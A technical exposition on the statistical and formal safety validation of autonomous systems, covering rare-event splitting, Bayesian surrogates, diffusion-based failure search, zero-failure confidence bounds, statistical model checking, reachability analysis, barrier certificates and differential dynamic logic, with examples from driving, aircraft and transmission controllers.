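*Multilevel splitting* breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. The tester chooses levels L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K for the robustness value ρ, where L_K is the failure threshold. A run can only fall below a level if it is also below all the higher ones, so

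P = P(ρ < L₁) · P(ρ < L₂ | ρ < L₁) · … · P(ρ < L_K | ρ < L_{K−1})

The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N inputs from the operating distribution and run them.
2. Sort the runs by robustness value and set the next level so that a fixed share, such as half, lies below it.
3. Discard the safer runs and replace them with copies of the others.
4. Move each copy by a short random walk that stays below the level and favours inputs that are likely under p.
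5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches the failure threshold, then multiply the shares.

If half the runs survive at each level, reaching a probability of one in a million takes about 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If the samples at each level are independent, each level adds 1/N to the squared relative error, for a total of 20/N, so N = 2,000 gives a 10% error. With ten random-walk steps per copy, the procedure takes about 200,000 runs, compared with 100 million for Monte Carlo sampling. For a probability of one in a billion, the procedure takes 30 levels and about 450,000 runs, compared with 100 billion. These figures are optimistic because real random walks leave the copies similar to their originals.

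In the two-region example, splitting begins with samples on both sides of zero. If the score measures the distance to the nearer failing region, about 8% of the final samples should lie above 5 and the rest below −4.5. Splitting can still miss a region if no early sample lies on the path towards it, or if the score drops only near the region's edge. If every passing run has the same robustness value, as with the gear requirements, splitting has no intermediate levels to use.

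Norden and colleagues applied splitting to OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system. They simulated six vehicles on a kilometre of motorway for up to 10 seconds, with random weather, starting positions and driving behaviour. They counted a run as a failure if the car came within 0.1 seconds of a collision at current speeds. They estimated a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 runs, or once in 1,250 miles under their traffic model.

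At that threshold, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate up to tenfold compared with Monte Carlo sampling with the same number of runs. For events more common than about 1 in 1,000, Monte Carlo was more efficient because splitting used runs on unnecessary levels. The researchers then trained a *normalizing flow* on the failures that splitting had found. This kind of neural network generates new samples and computes their probability density, so it can serve as a proposal. Sampling from the flow reduced the variance about a hundredfold compared with Monte Carlo, even when Monte Carlo was given extra runs to make up for those used in splitting. The reference value came from about 160,000 Monte Carlo runs, which would contain only about 16 failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000, so the true rate could easily differ from the reference value by a quarter.

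The likelihoods also helped rank the failures. Heavy rain and direct sunlight both disrupted OpenPilot's vision system, but under the traffic model the median rain failure was twice as likely as the median sunlight failure.

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) describes an algorithm that reduces the amount of simulation by copying partial runs. The algorithm continuously computes the STL robustness value during a run. When it copies a run, it keeps everything up to the moment the value first falls below the current level and simulates only the remainder, with new random sensor errors. This suits failures that develop gradually, such as a car drifting towards an obstacle after several poor position estimates. On a motorway lane change, the method gave better estimates than Monte Carlo and importance sampling did, with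 fewer simulations. It requires a simulator that can restart from the middle of a run.

Engineers also call splitting *subset simulation*. *From Research to Practice (2026)*, a review that asked industry practitioners about academic methods for testing driving systems, found that some practitioners already use it. They said the main difficulty is handling scenarios with many parameters.

### Bayesian safety validation

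When a simulation is expensive, even 50,000 runs may be too many. Moss and colleagues designed *Bayesian safety validation* to work with about 1,000. It fits a Gaussian process to the runs so far and uses it to predict the chance of failure at every untried input. The system only has to report pass or fail, so the method works without a robustness value. Each iteration makes three runs, chosen by different rules:

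- One explores inputs where the prediction is uncertain.
- One refines the predicted boundary between passing and failing inputs.
- One draws a sample from the predicted failing region, weighted by the operating distribution.

The first two rules also favour likely inputs at the start, but this preference fades as the search continues. Finally, for a deterministic system with two inputs, the method lays a 500 × 500 grid over the input range. To estimate the probability of failure, it adds up the operating likelihoods of the points that the surrogate predicts will fail and divides the total by the sum of the likelihoods of all the points.

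On three artificial problems with known failure probabilities, the estimates converged in fewer than 1,000 runs. Monte Carlo sampling and *population Monte Carlo*, an adaptive form of importance sampling, were less accurate, even with up to 252,500 runs each. On one of the problems, Monte Carlo sampling found no failures.

Another experiment tested whether the three rules for choosing inputs improved the estimates, or whether the Gaussian process was accurate enough without them. The researchers fitted the same kind of surrogate to 999 uniformly random inputs, and its estimates were wrong by 26%, 17% and 5% on the three problems. With inputs chosen by the rules, the errors were all below 1%. On the third problem, though, an ordinary grid of inputs also gave an error below 1%.

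They also tried the rules separately on a problem with two square failing regions, using only 90 runs. Sampling the predicted failing region produced failures in 71% of runs, but its estimate was wrong by 22%. Exploration produced failures in only 4% of runs, and its estimate was wrong by 4%. Boundary refinement's estimate was wrong by 94%, because without exploration it can concentrate on one region and neglect the other. With all three rules together, the estimate was wrong by 3.6%.

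For the runway detector, the inputs were the aircraft's glide angle and its distance from the runway. The estimated failure rate settled at 0.58% after a little over 400 runs. There was no known value to compare it with, although at this rate about 17,000 Monte Carlo runs could check it with a 10% error.

The two-input grid does not scale, since ten inputs with 500 values each would need about 10²⁷ points. The estimate also depends on the surrogate's predictions, so it will be too low if the surrogate wrongly marks a region of likely inputs as safe. Other methods use the surrogate only to choose the proposal, an approach that *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation (2026)* describes as common. Real runs then determine which inputs fail. A poor surrogate mainly makes the estimate less efficient, as long as the proposal samples every failing region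 often enough.

### Generating varied failures

Recent work generates whole sequences of disturbances with *diffusion models*, neural networks that learn to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. DiFS, the method of Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, trains a diffusion model to generate disturbances that lead to a target robustness value. DiFS first samples disturbances from the operating distribution and runs the system with them, then retrains the model on those that came closest to failure. It lowers the target each round until the model generates failures.

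*Coverage* is the share of failures in the Monte Carlo reference set that have a generated failure nearby. On the lunar lander, with 400 disturbance values per run, DiFS achieved 88% coverage. The cross-entropy method found no failures. Adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure, made the lander fail in 91% of runs but covered only 3% of the reference set, because it kept producing much the same failure. On an F-16 problem with 1,200 values, coverage was 98% for DiFS, 34% for cross-entropy and 0.2% for adaptive stress testing.

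In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model that can generate varied failures from any starting traffic situation at a four-way intersection.

In July 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues from Stanford and Torc Robotics tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks with both DiFS and adaptive stress testing, in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a car cutting in front of a truck and added random errors to the truck's measurement of the car's position. Monte Carlo sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and DiFS caused collisions in 3% of 300 runs.

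The collisions DiFS found required much more plausible sensor errors than those found by adaptive stress testing. The errors' log-likelihood, summed up to the collision, averaged about −1,490 for DiFS and −2,870 for adaptive stress testing, but these sums also depend on when the collision occurs. By the researchers' braking criterion, the truck could no longer have avoided four of the nine DiFS collisions, and they attributed the other five to the planner. An engineer deciding what to fix first would probably learn more from these five than from hundreds of near-identical collisions caused by extreme errors.

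The comparison of 300 runs with 2,000 leaves out the 1,000 training runs that each method also used. Even with these included, both methods found collisions in fewer runs than the 2,000 in which Monte Carlo found none. But the experiment does not estimate how often the truck would crash. The error distribution was an upper limit taken from a sensor requirement, not a measurement of real sensors. Even under that distribution, the 3% collision rate of DiFS applies only to runs drawn from its trained generator, and converting it into a failure probability would require weighting each run by p(x)/q(x). The Monte Carlo runs were drawn directly from p and need no weights, but they contained no collisions.

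## What follows when no failure is found

In the truck experiment, Monte Carlo sampling produced 2,000 runs without a collision. This result is weaker evidence than a counterexample. If the truck collided in 1% of runs drawn this way, the chance of 2,000 collision-free runs would be about 1 in 500 million. A tester can use this reasoning to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability if the runs meet certain conditions.

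### The zero-failure bound

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, all n runs pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean result would have a chance of only 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If n independent random runs produce no failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure per run is about 3/n. The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. For the truck, the limit is 0.15%. After 1,500 runs without a failure, the competition's budget for one trial, it is 0.2%. Reaching a limit of 10⁻⁹ would take about 3 billion runs without a failure, or 95 years of computing at one second per run.

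The formula has these premises:

- The inputs follow the operating distribution.
- The runs are independent.
- The controller stays the same throughout.
- The verdict on every run is correct.
- The tester fixes the number of runs in advance, and none of them fails.

The 95% describes the reliability of the procedure, not of the controller. Suppose 1,000 teams each run 1,500 tests on a controller that fails in 0.3% of runs. About 11 teams will see no failures and wrongly report that the failure rate is below 0.2%. This is well within the 5% of teams that the procedure allows to be wrong. Saying that p is below 0.2% with 95% probability is a different claim, which requires an assumption about how likely different values of p were before the test.

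### When a premise fails

Testing with the wrong distribution can make the reported limit on the failure probability too low. Suppose engineers have fixed the previous section's drone so that it no longer fails in strong gusts, but not the fault between 2.00 and 2.04 metres per second, and they now test gusts drawn evenly from 0 to 40. The remaining fault takes up 0.1% of that range, so 1,500 runs have a 22% chance of missing it. If they miss it, the engineers would report a limit of 0.2% for a drone that fails in 0.7% of landings. That figure is a valid limit on the failing volume, but not on the failure probability.

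Testers can still put a limit on the failure probability in use if they know how much the inputs in use differ in distribution from those in the tests. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most c times the limit from the tests. For the drone, c is 20 because gusts near zero are 20 times as likely in use as in the tests, so the limit rises from 0.2% to 4%.

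Runs that depend on each other provide less evidence than independent ones. If a tester takes 50 random drives and makes 30 barely different copies of each, the 1,500 runs may provide little more evidence than the original 50, which give an upper limit of 5.8% on the failure probability. Running simulations in parallel can also bias the results. If failing runs take longer to simulate, the first 1,500 results from a cluster will contain too few of them. *Improvements in Statistical Model Checking* (Parmentier, 2025) gives conditions under which parallel sampling avoids this bias.

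After a repair, the count of failure-free runs restarts, because runs of the old program are not runs of the new one. Repeated restarts can make a clean batch misleading. Suppose a controller fails in 0.2% of runs, and after every failed batch of 1,500 the team makes a repair that has no effect. Each batch has a 5% chance of having no failures, so the team has about an even chance of getting a clean batch within 14 attempts. If it reports only that batch, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

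Wrong verdicts also weaken the limit. If the monitor misses half of all violations at random, the limit doubles to 0.4%. If it always misses one kind of violation, such as a brief peak between samples, the runs give no limit on that kind.

The data are still useful if a run fails. With one failure in n runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, which is 0.32% for 1,500 runs. With two failures in 1,500 runs, it is 0.42%. A failing run must stay in the count even if someone has since explained the failure.

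### Clean runs from a guided search

A guided search chooses each input using the results of earlier runs, so (1 − p)^n is no longer the chance of finding no failure in n runs. A search that has settled in a safe part of the input range will continue almost indefinitely without finding a failure, whatever p is.

The error can be large. ForeSee found no failure in ten trials on CC2, one of the five-car requirements. If each trial used its full budget, they produced 15,000 runs without a failure, and the formula would limit the failing volume to 0.02%. But random sampling needed an average of only 12.4 runs to find a failure, which implies that about 8% of inputs fail, 400 times that limit.

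The formula does work if each whole search counts as one trial. If ten independent searches find no failure, then at 95% confidence, another search with the same settings has at most a 26% chance of finding one. This figure limits the search's chance of finding a failure in this controller, not how often the controller fails. A good search that finds nothing may well be stronger evidence than the same number of random runs, but to quantify that evidence, the tester would need to know how often the search finds failures in similar controllers that have them.

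A practical compromise is to reserve some runs for plain sampling. If a tool draws every second input from the operating distribution regardless of earlier results, 750 of its 1,500 runs satisfy the premises and give a limit of 0.4%. Importance sampling can also use deliberately chosen distributions, because the tester knows and can correct for them.

### Counterexamples below the bound

A system with a small failure probability can still have counterexamples. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) tested the F-16 ground-avoidance system at different initial altitudes. At 2,338.4 feet, 250,000 uniform random runs found no crash, which limits the failing volume to 0.0012%. Their guided algorithm, with the same total number of runs across 50 repetitions, found crashes in 4 of them. In the worst of these, the aircraft went about half an inch below ground level. The two results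 are consistent because the limit allows up to 12 failing inputs in a million.

No number of passing runs can prove that a controller never fails, because any finite set of them also fits a model that fails elsewhere. For example, someone could take a transmission controller that has passed a set of test drives and add a rule that holds the throttle open and ignores the brake whenever all ten control values are closer to those of one untested drive than to those of any tested drive. The altered controller would produce the same test results as the original. If the rule applied only when each value was in a particular 1% of its range, it would affect 10⁻²⁰ of the possible inputs, and even a billion random runs would almost certainly miss it.

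Real programs can contain faults of this kind, for example in code that runs only when a counter has one particular value. Ruling them out requires a further assumption about the program or the physics. A later section explains which assumptions make it possible to prove safety from samples.

### Statistical model checking

The zero-failure bound is a special case of several more general methods. One of these, *statistical model checking*, uses random simulations to decide whether a system is likely enough to meet a requirement. Parmentier describes it as a compromise between ordinary tests, which do not quantify confidence, and exhaustive model checking, which becomes infeasible because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables.

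One version estimates p to within a chosen error ε. If the tester makes

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs, the observed share of failures differs from p by more than ε with a probability of at most δ. For an error of one percentage point and δ = 5%, this takes 18,445 runs. It costs more than the zero-failure bound because it works for any value of p, with any number of failures.

Another version uses a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The tester chooses an acceptable failure probability p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁, and after each run computes how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀. With k failures in n runs, this ratio is

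Λ = (p₁/p₀)^k · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n−k)

The tester accepts the controller when Λ falls to β/(1 − α) and rejects it when Λ reaches (1 − β)/α. α is roughly the permitted chance of rejecting a controller with p ≤ p₀, and β is roughly that of accepting one with p ≥ p₁. With p₀ = 0.1%, p₁ = 0.2% and both error rates at 5%, the tester accepts after about 2,940 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 690 runs to that number. If p lies between p₀ and p₁, the test does not guarantee either answer. With p₀ = 0 and α = 0, one failure is enough to reject, and the test reduces to the zero-failure bound.

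Both versions still need independent runs from the operating distribution, a fixed controller and correct verdicts.

### The scenario approach

Engineers often use the same simulations to tune a controller and to judge it, which makes the results look too good. The *scenario approach* corrects for this. The designer draws N independent scenarios, then picks the cheapest design that meets the constraint in all of them. Let V be the chance that this design violates the constraint in a new scenario. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that for a design with d adjustable numbers

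P(V > ε) ≤ Σᵢ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i), with i from 0 to d − 1

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The theorem requires the objective function and the constraint in each scenario to be convex in the design variables, which roughly means that a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. The problem must also have exactly one best solution. Tuning a controller that has gear shifts or a neural network is usually not a convex problem.

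With one adjustable number, the sum has only the term (1 − ε)^N, which gives the zero-failure bound again. For ten adjustable numbers and 1,500 scenarios, the limit is about 1.0% at 95% confidence, five times the limit for a design fixed before the test.

The one-number case is useful even when there is no design to tune. The number can be the highest margin that all runs achieve, which is the lowest robustness value observed. If the lowest value in 1,500 runs is +3 miles per hour, then at 95% confidence, at most 0.2% of future runs will have a smaller margin.

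### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* reaches a similar conclusion by ranking the runs. Suppose a tester has n runs and will make one more in the same way. If every ordering of the n + 1 runs is equally likely, each run is equally likely to have the lowest robustness value. The new run therefore scores below all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/(n + 1), and below the k-th lowest of them with probability at most k/(n + 1).

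The premise, called *exchangeability*, is slightly weaker than independence, and the method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. For n = 1,500, the probability of a new lowest value is at most 0.067%, a third of the zero-failure limit.

The smaller number comes from a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over repetitions of the whole experiment, including the first 1,500 runs. An unlucky set of runs can leave a higher risk, and in up to 5% of sets the risk exceeds 0.2%. A tester who wants 95% confidence about the set actually drawn needs the earlier formula.

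Conformal prediction can also put an error margin on a surrogate model. If the surrogate's predictions were too optimistic by more than 2 miles per hour in only 1% of fresh test runs, a predicted margin above 2 miles per hour will usually mean a pass. This holds for new inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, but not for an input that a search selected because the surrogate's prediction there was extreme, since the surrogate is often most wrong on such inputs. Pedrielli and colleagues describe an earlier method that applies a conformal technique separately to each part of the input range, but the tester has to supply the sampling distribution.

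### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft reliability requirements are far too strict to verify with 1,500 or even a million runs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a typical target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years of testing for one copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies tested at once. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the target takes three times as long, with no failures during the test.

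They also examine ways around the calculation, such as *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of these bugs alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

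Redundancy seems more promising, but it helps less when programs fail on the same inputs. Three separately written programs can vote, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on about 3 in a trillion. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict.

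Testing cannot easily establish independence at lower failure rates, either. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If all failure rates seem equally plausible beforehand, a system that has worked for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours with probability

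t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only one half. Expecting a billion hours of safe operation requires either about a billion hours of evidence or a strong belief from another source. Littlewood and Strigini discuss such sources, including good engineering practice and models of the system's structure, and conclude that combining them helps but does not reach the required levels.

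These arguments limit what an engineer can demonstrate, but a program may be that reliable even if no one can show it. The arguments also depend on the system. Butler and Finelli accept that a slow system could pass the test in about 1.3 years if it receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, but they regard such systems as outside real-time control. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Ashmore worries that standards will therefore omit it, and that engineers who merely follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk.

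Simulations can run faster than real time and on many processors. If each run takes one second to compute, 1,000 processors can complete 3 billion runs in about 35 days. But the target is usually a rate per hour, and a run may cover only 20 seconds of operation. If an hour of operation is equivalent to 180 independent runs, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires 540 billion runs without a failure, which would take about 17 years on the same machines. Even then, the limit on the failure rate applies only to the simulator, and a modelling error that affects one flight in a million would matter more than the failure rates being tested for.

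### Test driving

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse, it would have to drive

2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same for all those miles, which no developer would accept.

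One reply is to measure more common events. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation gives 3.9 million miles, which the fleet could cover in about two months. This is practical, but it only puts an upper limit on the injury rate. A conclusion about deaths requires an assumption about how injury and death rates are related, and self-driving cars may have a different mix of minor and fatal crashes from human drivers.

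In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object that such calculations ignore everything engineers knew before the road test. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a limited prior claim and assumes the worst about whatever that claim leaves open.

For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure beforehand that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the worst case, the other 10% of their belief is on rates just above the human rate, which are the hardest to detect in a road test. They would then need about 76 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the car is no worse than a human driver. If they were only 50% sure at the start, they would need 300 million miles, and at 10% they would need 524 million. A prior belief helps only if it is already strong, and the road test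 cannot justify it. Engineers have to justify it with earlier evidence, such as the design, simulations or proofs about parts of the system.

### Part-X and a failing volume of zero

Part-X is meant to bound the failing volume using a guided search. It divides the input range into boxes and fits a Gaussian process to the robustness values in each. It labels a box safe if the predictions stay above zero throughout the box even after subtracting a margin for uncertainty, and violating if they stay below zero even after adding the margin. It splits the remaining boxes and runs more tests in them. It then estimates the failing volume as the share of the input range where the fitted processes predict a negative value.

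*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues, 2023) presents its algorithm as a source of formal guarantees. Because the search chooses its own inputs, the inference depends on the fitted Gaussian processes, not on a count of runs without a failure. The theorems in the 2021 paper assume that robustness is smooth within parts of the range, that the model fitted to the initial runs in each box passes cross-validation, and that the Gaussian process's parameters are known. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate those parameters from the same runs.

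In the 2026 competition, Part-X was the only tool with such limits. Khandait and colleagues give a 95% interval for each requirement, based on ten trials of up to 2,000 runs. The table compares some of these intervals with the failing volumes implied by random sampling, both for the prescribed input format. The ranges for random sampling are 95% intervals calculated from the average number of runs, except for AT1, where random sampling found no violation and the zero-failure bound applies.

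| Requirement | Random sampling, average runs | Implied failing volume | Part-X interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | none in 15,000 | at most 0.02% | 0 to 0.06% |
| AT51 | 20.5 | 2.3% to 8% | 22% to 59% |
| AT52 | 74.1 | 0.6% to 2.3% | 0 to 0 |
| AT54 | 47.9 | 1.0% to 3.6% | 0 to 7.7% |
| AT6b | 472.2 | 0.10% to 0.36% | 3.4% to 20% |

On AT52, the second-gear version of AT51, Part-X found violations in all ten trials, after 66.5 runs on average, yet its interval for the failing volume is zero to zero. Random sampling also found violations in all ten trials, and its average of 74.1 runs implies that about 1.3% of inputs fail. A mismatch of input formats does not explain the conflict, because with free-form inputs random sampling needed only 4.1 runs and the Part-X interval was 18% to 90%. Ernst (2022), in *ARCH-COMP 2022*, had already published both conflicting figures, so a difference between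 editions does not explain it either.

The estimated failing volume of zero also conflicts with the method's assumption that the robustness value is smooth. If it is smooth around a failing input, nearby inputs fail too, so the failing volume must be above zero. The likely cause is a poor fit, because a Gaussian process is badly suited to the plateaus and jumps that the gear rules produce. With many passing runs around a few failing ones, it can predict positive values almost everywhere and leave the failures as isolated points.

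An interval of zero width probably means that all ten trials made the same error. In the F-16 experiments, the printed limits match the average estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations across repetitions, cut off at zero. Such an interval measures how much the estimates vary, but not any bias they share. For Himmelblau's function, a standard two-dimensional test problem, repeated Part-X runs all gave a failing area close to 17.65, whereas 150,000 random samples gave 17.03, with a sampling error of about 0.2.

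Part-X can also overestimate the share of inputs that fail. On AT6b, the lower end of its interval is 3.4%. If that many inputs failed, random sampling would take about 29 runs to find one, but it took 472, and Part-X took 308.

An interval of zero to zero for the failing volume is most dangerous when the search has found no failure. Part-X found no violation of CC4, another five-car requirement, and reported zero to zero, although CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight of ten trials. Even 15,000 random runs without a violation would have been consistent with a failing volume of up to 0.02%.

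The organisers write that they "refrain from an in-depth analysis of these results", so the cause of the AT52 figure remains unconfirmed. A tester can catch an error of this size by setting aside some runs for uniform random sampling. On AT52, about 220 such runs would have a 95% chance of including a violation.

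## Proving that a closed loop is safe

Testing examines one run at a time, so it always leaves some allowed inputs untried. A proof must cover every allowed input. An engineer can construct one by computing with whole sets of states, by finding a boundary that no run can cross, or by deriving the requirement from the model's equations in a formal logic.

All three approaches work on a small invented example. Suppose a lane-keeping controller corrects a car's steering at regular intervals. Let x be the car's distance from the centre of the lane in metres, negative on the left, and let w be a crosswind that can take any value from −0.5 to 0.5 at each step. One step later, the distance is

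x′ = 0.9x + 0.1w

The controller reduces the car's distance from the centre by a tenth, and the wind adds at most 5 centimetres. The car starts anywhere between −1 and 1 and must never get more than 1 metre from the centre.

### Following a set instead of a run

*Reachability analysis* computes where the system can go from all starting states at once:

1. Represent the starting states as a set, here the interval from −1 to 1.
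2. Compute where one step can take that set under every allowed disturbance.
3. Enclose the result in a shape that is simple enough to store.
4. Check whether the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set. If it does, this attempt at a proof has failed.
5. Otherwise, repeat from step 2.

In the example, the largest next value comes from the largest x and w, which gives 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.95. The next two upper bounds are 0.905 and 0.8645. After k steps the upper bound is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.9^k, which tends to 0.5, and the lower bound is its negative. So no sequence of gusts, however long, can push the car more than 1 metre from the centre, which no number of runs could show on their own.

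Random runs would also underestimate how far the car can drift. If w is drawn uniformly at each step, the standard deviation of x settles at only 0.07 metres, whereas a steady wind at full strength pushes x towards 0.5 metres. If the requirement were to stay within 0.4 metres of the centre, a car starting there would violate it after 16 steps of full wind, but random sampling would practically never find that run.

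Real closed loops are harder to follow. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan point out that a physical system moves continuously, with no natural single step, that the sets of reachable states soon become too complicated to store, and that computing one set after another may never end. Tools therefore divide time into short steps and usually stop at a fixed time. For each step, they compute a set that contains every state the system can reach during that step, so the proof also covers the time between samples.

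The enclosure is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it contains every state the system can reach and usually some that it cannot. If it contains no unsafe state, the model is safe. The same calculation can run backwards from the unsafe set, in which case the model is safe if the result contains no starting state.

The choice of shape greatly affects how much a tool overestimates the set of reachable states. Suppose a system with two variables rotates every state by 45 degrees per step, so that each state returns to its starting point after eight steps. A tool that stores upright boxes has to enclose a tilted square in an upright one at each step, which makes the box √2 times as wide. After eight steps, the box is 16 times too wide.

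A *zonotope*, which is a centre plus a sum of line segments, can tilt, so it avoids this error. But every new disturbance adds segments, and merging some of them to save memory brings part of the error back. *Taylor models* can bend as well as tilt. They describe the reachable states by a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto et al., 2026), which covers nonlinear systems, explains how the tool JuliaReach makes such a step rigorous. The tool first computes the polynomial without a guarantee and picks a candidate error interval. It then inserts both into the system's equations and checks whether the resulting error lies inside that interval. If it doesn't, the tool widens the interval or shortens the time step.

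### False alarms and splitting

When an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the overlap may contain only states that the system cannot reach. Suppose the next state is x · (1 − x), where the current state x is between 0 and 1. The true results lie between 0 and 0.25. Simple interval arithmetic treats x and 1 − x as unrelated, so it multiplies [0, 1] by [0, 1] and gets [0, 1]. If values above 0.4 are unsafe, the overlap is a false alarm.

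Splitting the starting interval reduces the error. Splitting it into halves lowers the upper bound to 0.5, and splitting it into quarters lowers it to 0.375, which proves safety. But four pieces per variable make 16 pieces for two variables and nearly 17 million for twelve, so tools try to split only the variables that matter most.

Different tools can produce enclosures of very different widths. In one competition problem, a model of enzyme reactions with seven variables, JuliaReach's final enclosure of one variable was 0.031 wide for the largest set of starting values, while another tool, DynIbex, produced one 2.07 wide. Both enclosures contain every reachable value, so the system cannot reach more than 98% of DynIbex's enclosure. DynIbex still proved the requirement because its enclosure did not touch the unsafe set. It had to split the starting set into 64 pieces and took 1,820 seconds,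 compared with 29 seconds for a starting set half as wide in each variable.

If an overlap remains after splitting, the model may be unsafe or the pieces may still be too large. The engineer cannot tell which from the enclosure alone, and needs either a finer analysis or a failing run.

### Boundaries that no run can cross

An *invariant* is a set of states that no run can leave. If it contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the model is safe for all time. An engineer who can guess such a set does not need to follow the system step by step.

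In the lane-keeping example, the interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant. If |x| ≤ 1, then

|x′| ≤ 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.95 ≤ 1

This single line replaces the sequence of enclosures. An interval can look safe without being an invariant. The interval from −0.4 to 0.4 is not an invariant, because full wind takes the car from 0.4 to 0.41. The smallest invariant interval around the centre is −0.5 to 0.5.

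A *barrier certificate* describes such a set with a function B:

- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- No allowed step or movement leads from a state where B is zero or negative to one where it is positive.

For the car, B(x) = x² − 1 meets all three conditions. The method is particularly useful in continuous time, because it does not require solving the differential equation. Suppose the car instead obeys dx/dt = −x + w, with the same wind. Along any run, B changes at the rate

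dB/dt = 2x · (−x + w)

At x = 1 and x = −1, this rate is at most −1 whatever the wind does, so the car always moves inwards at the boundary and cannot cross it.

For larger systems, a program can search for B. The tool PRoTECT takes a polynomial with unknown coefficients and looks for values that turn each condition into a sum of squares, which can never be negative. On the enzyme model, it found a certificate in 4.4 seconds for each of the three starting sets. These certificates cover unlimited time, although the competition problem covered only the first 20 time units.

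On another problem, two coupled oscillators, PRoTECT took 338 seconds and found a certificate valid only within a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁷. This is not yet strictly a proof, because the conditions might fail by a tiny amount. The method also needs equations that are polynomial or can be rewritten as polynomials. PRoTECT could not handle a traffic problem, partly because the problem's equations contain the cosine of the car's heading.

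### Deriving safety in a logic

*Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for programs that include differential equations. In this logic, the claim about the lane-keeping car is

|x| ≤ 1 → [ { w := ∗; ?(|w| ≤ 0.5); x := 0.9x + 0.1w }∗ ] |x| ≤ 1

The first command gives w any value, and the question mark discards runs in which the wind is too strong. The star after the braces repeats the commands any number of times. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", so the formula means that a car that starts within 1 metre always stays within 1 metre.

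To prove that the closed loop is safe, the engineer supplies the invariant |x| ≤ 1. The prover must then show that the invariant holds at the start, that one round of commands preserves it, and that it implies the requirement. All three are statements about real numbers, which an arithmetic solver can check.

KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, can also prove claims with symbols in place of numbers. One competition problem is a chemical reaction with three concentrations:

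dx/dt = −αx + βyz
dy/dt = αx − βyz − γy²
dz/dt = γy²

The tools have to show that the total x + y + z stays almost constant. Adding the three equations cancels every term, so the total is exactly constant. KeYmaera X proved this for every choice of α, β and γ in 0.2 seconds. For the hardest of three fixed choices, the reachability tools took between 217 and 6,432 seconds and could only show that the total stays within a narrow interval.

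Most systems have no such cancellation. For the coupled oscillators, KeYmaera X proved safety only for a simplified version that fixed the coupling strength and covered 0.1 time units instead of 7. Even that proof took 54 million steps, which the computer completed in 6 seconds.

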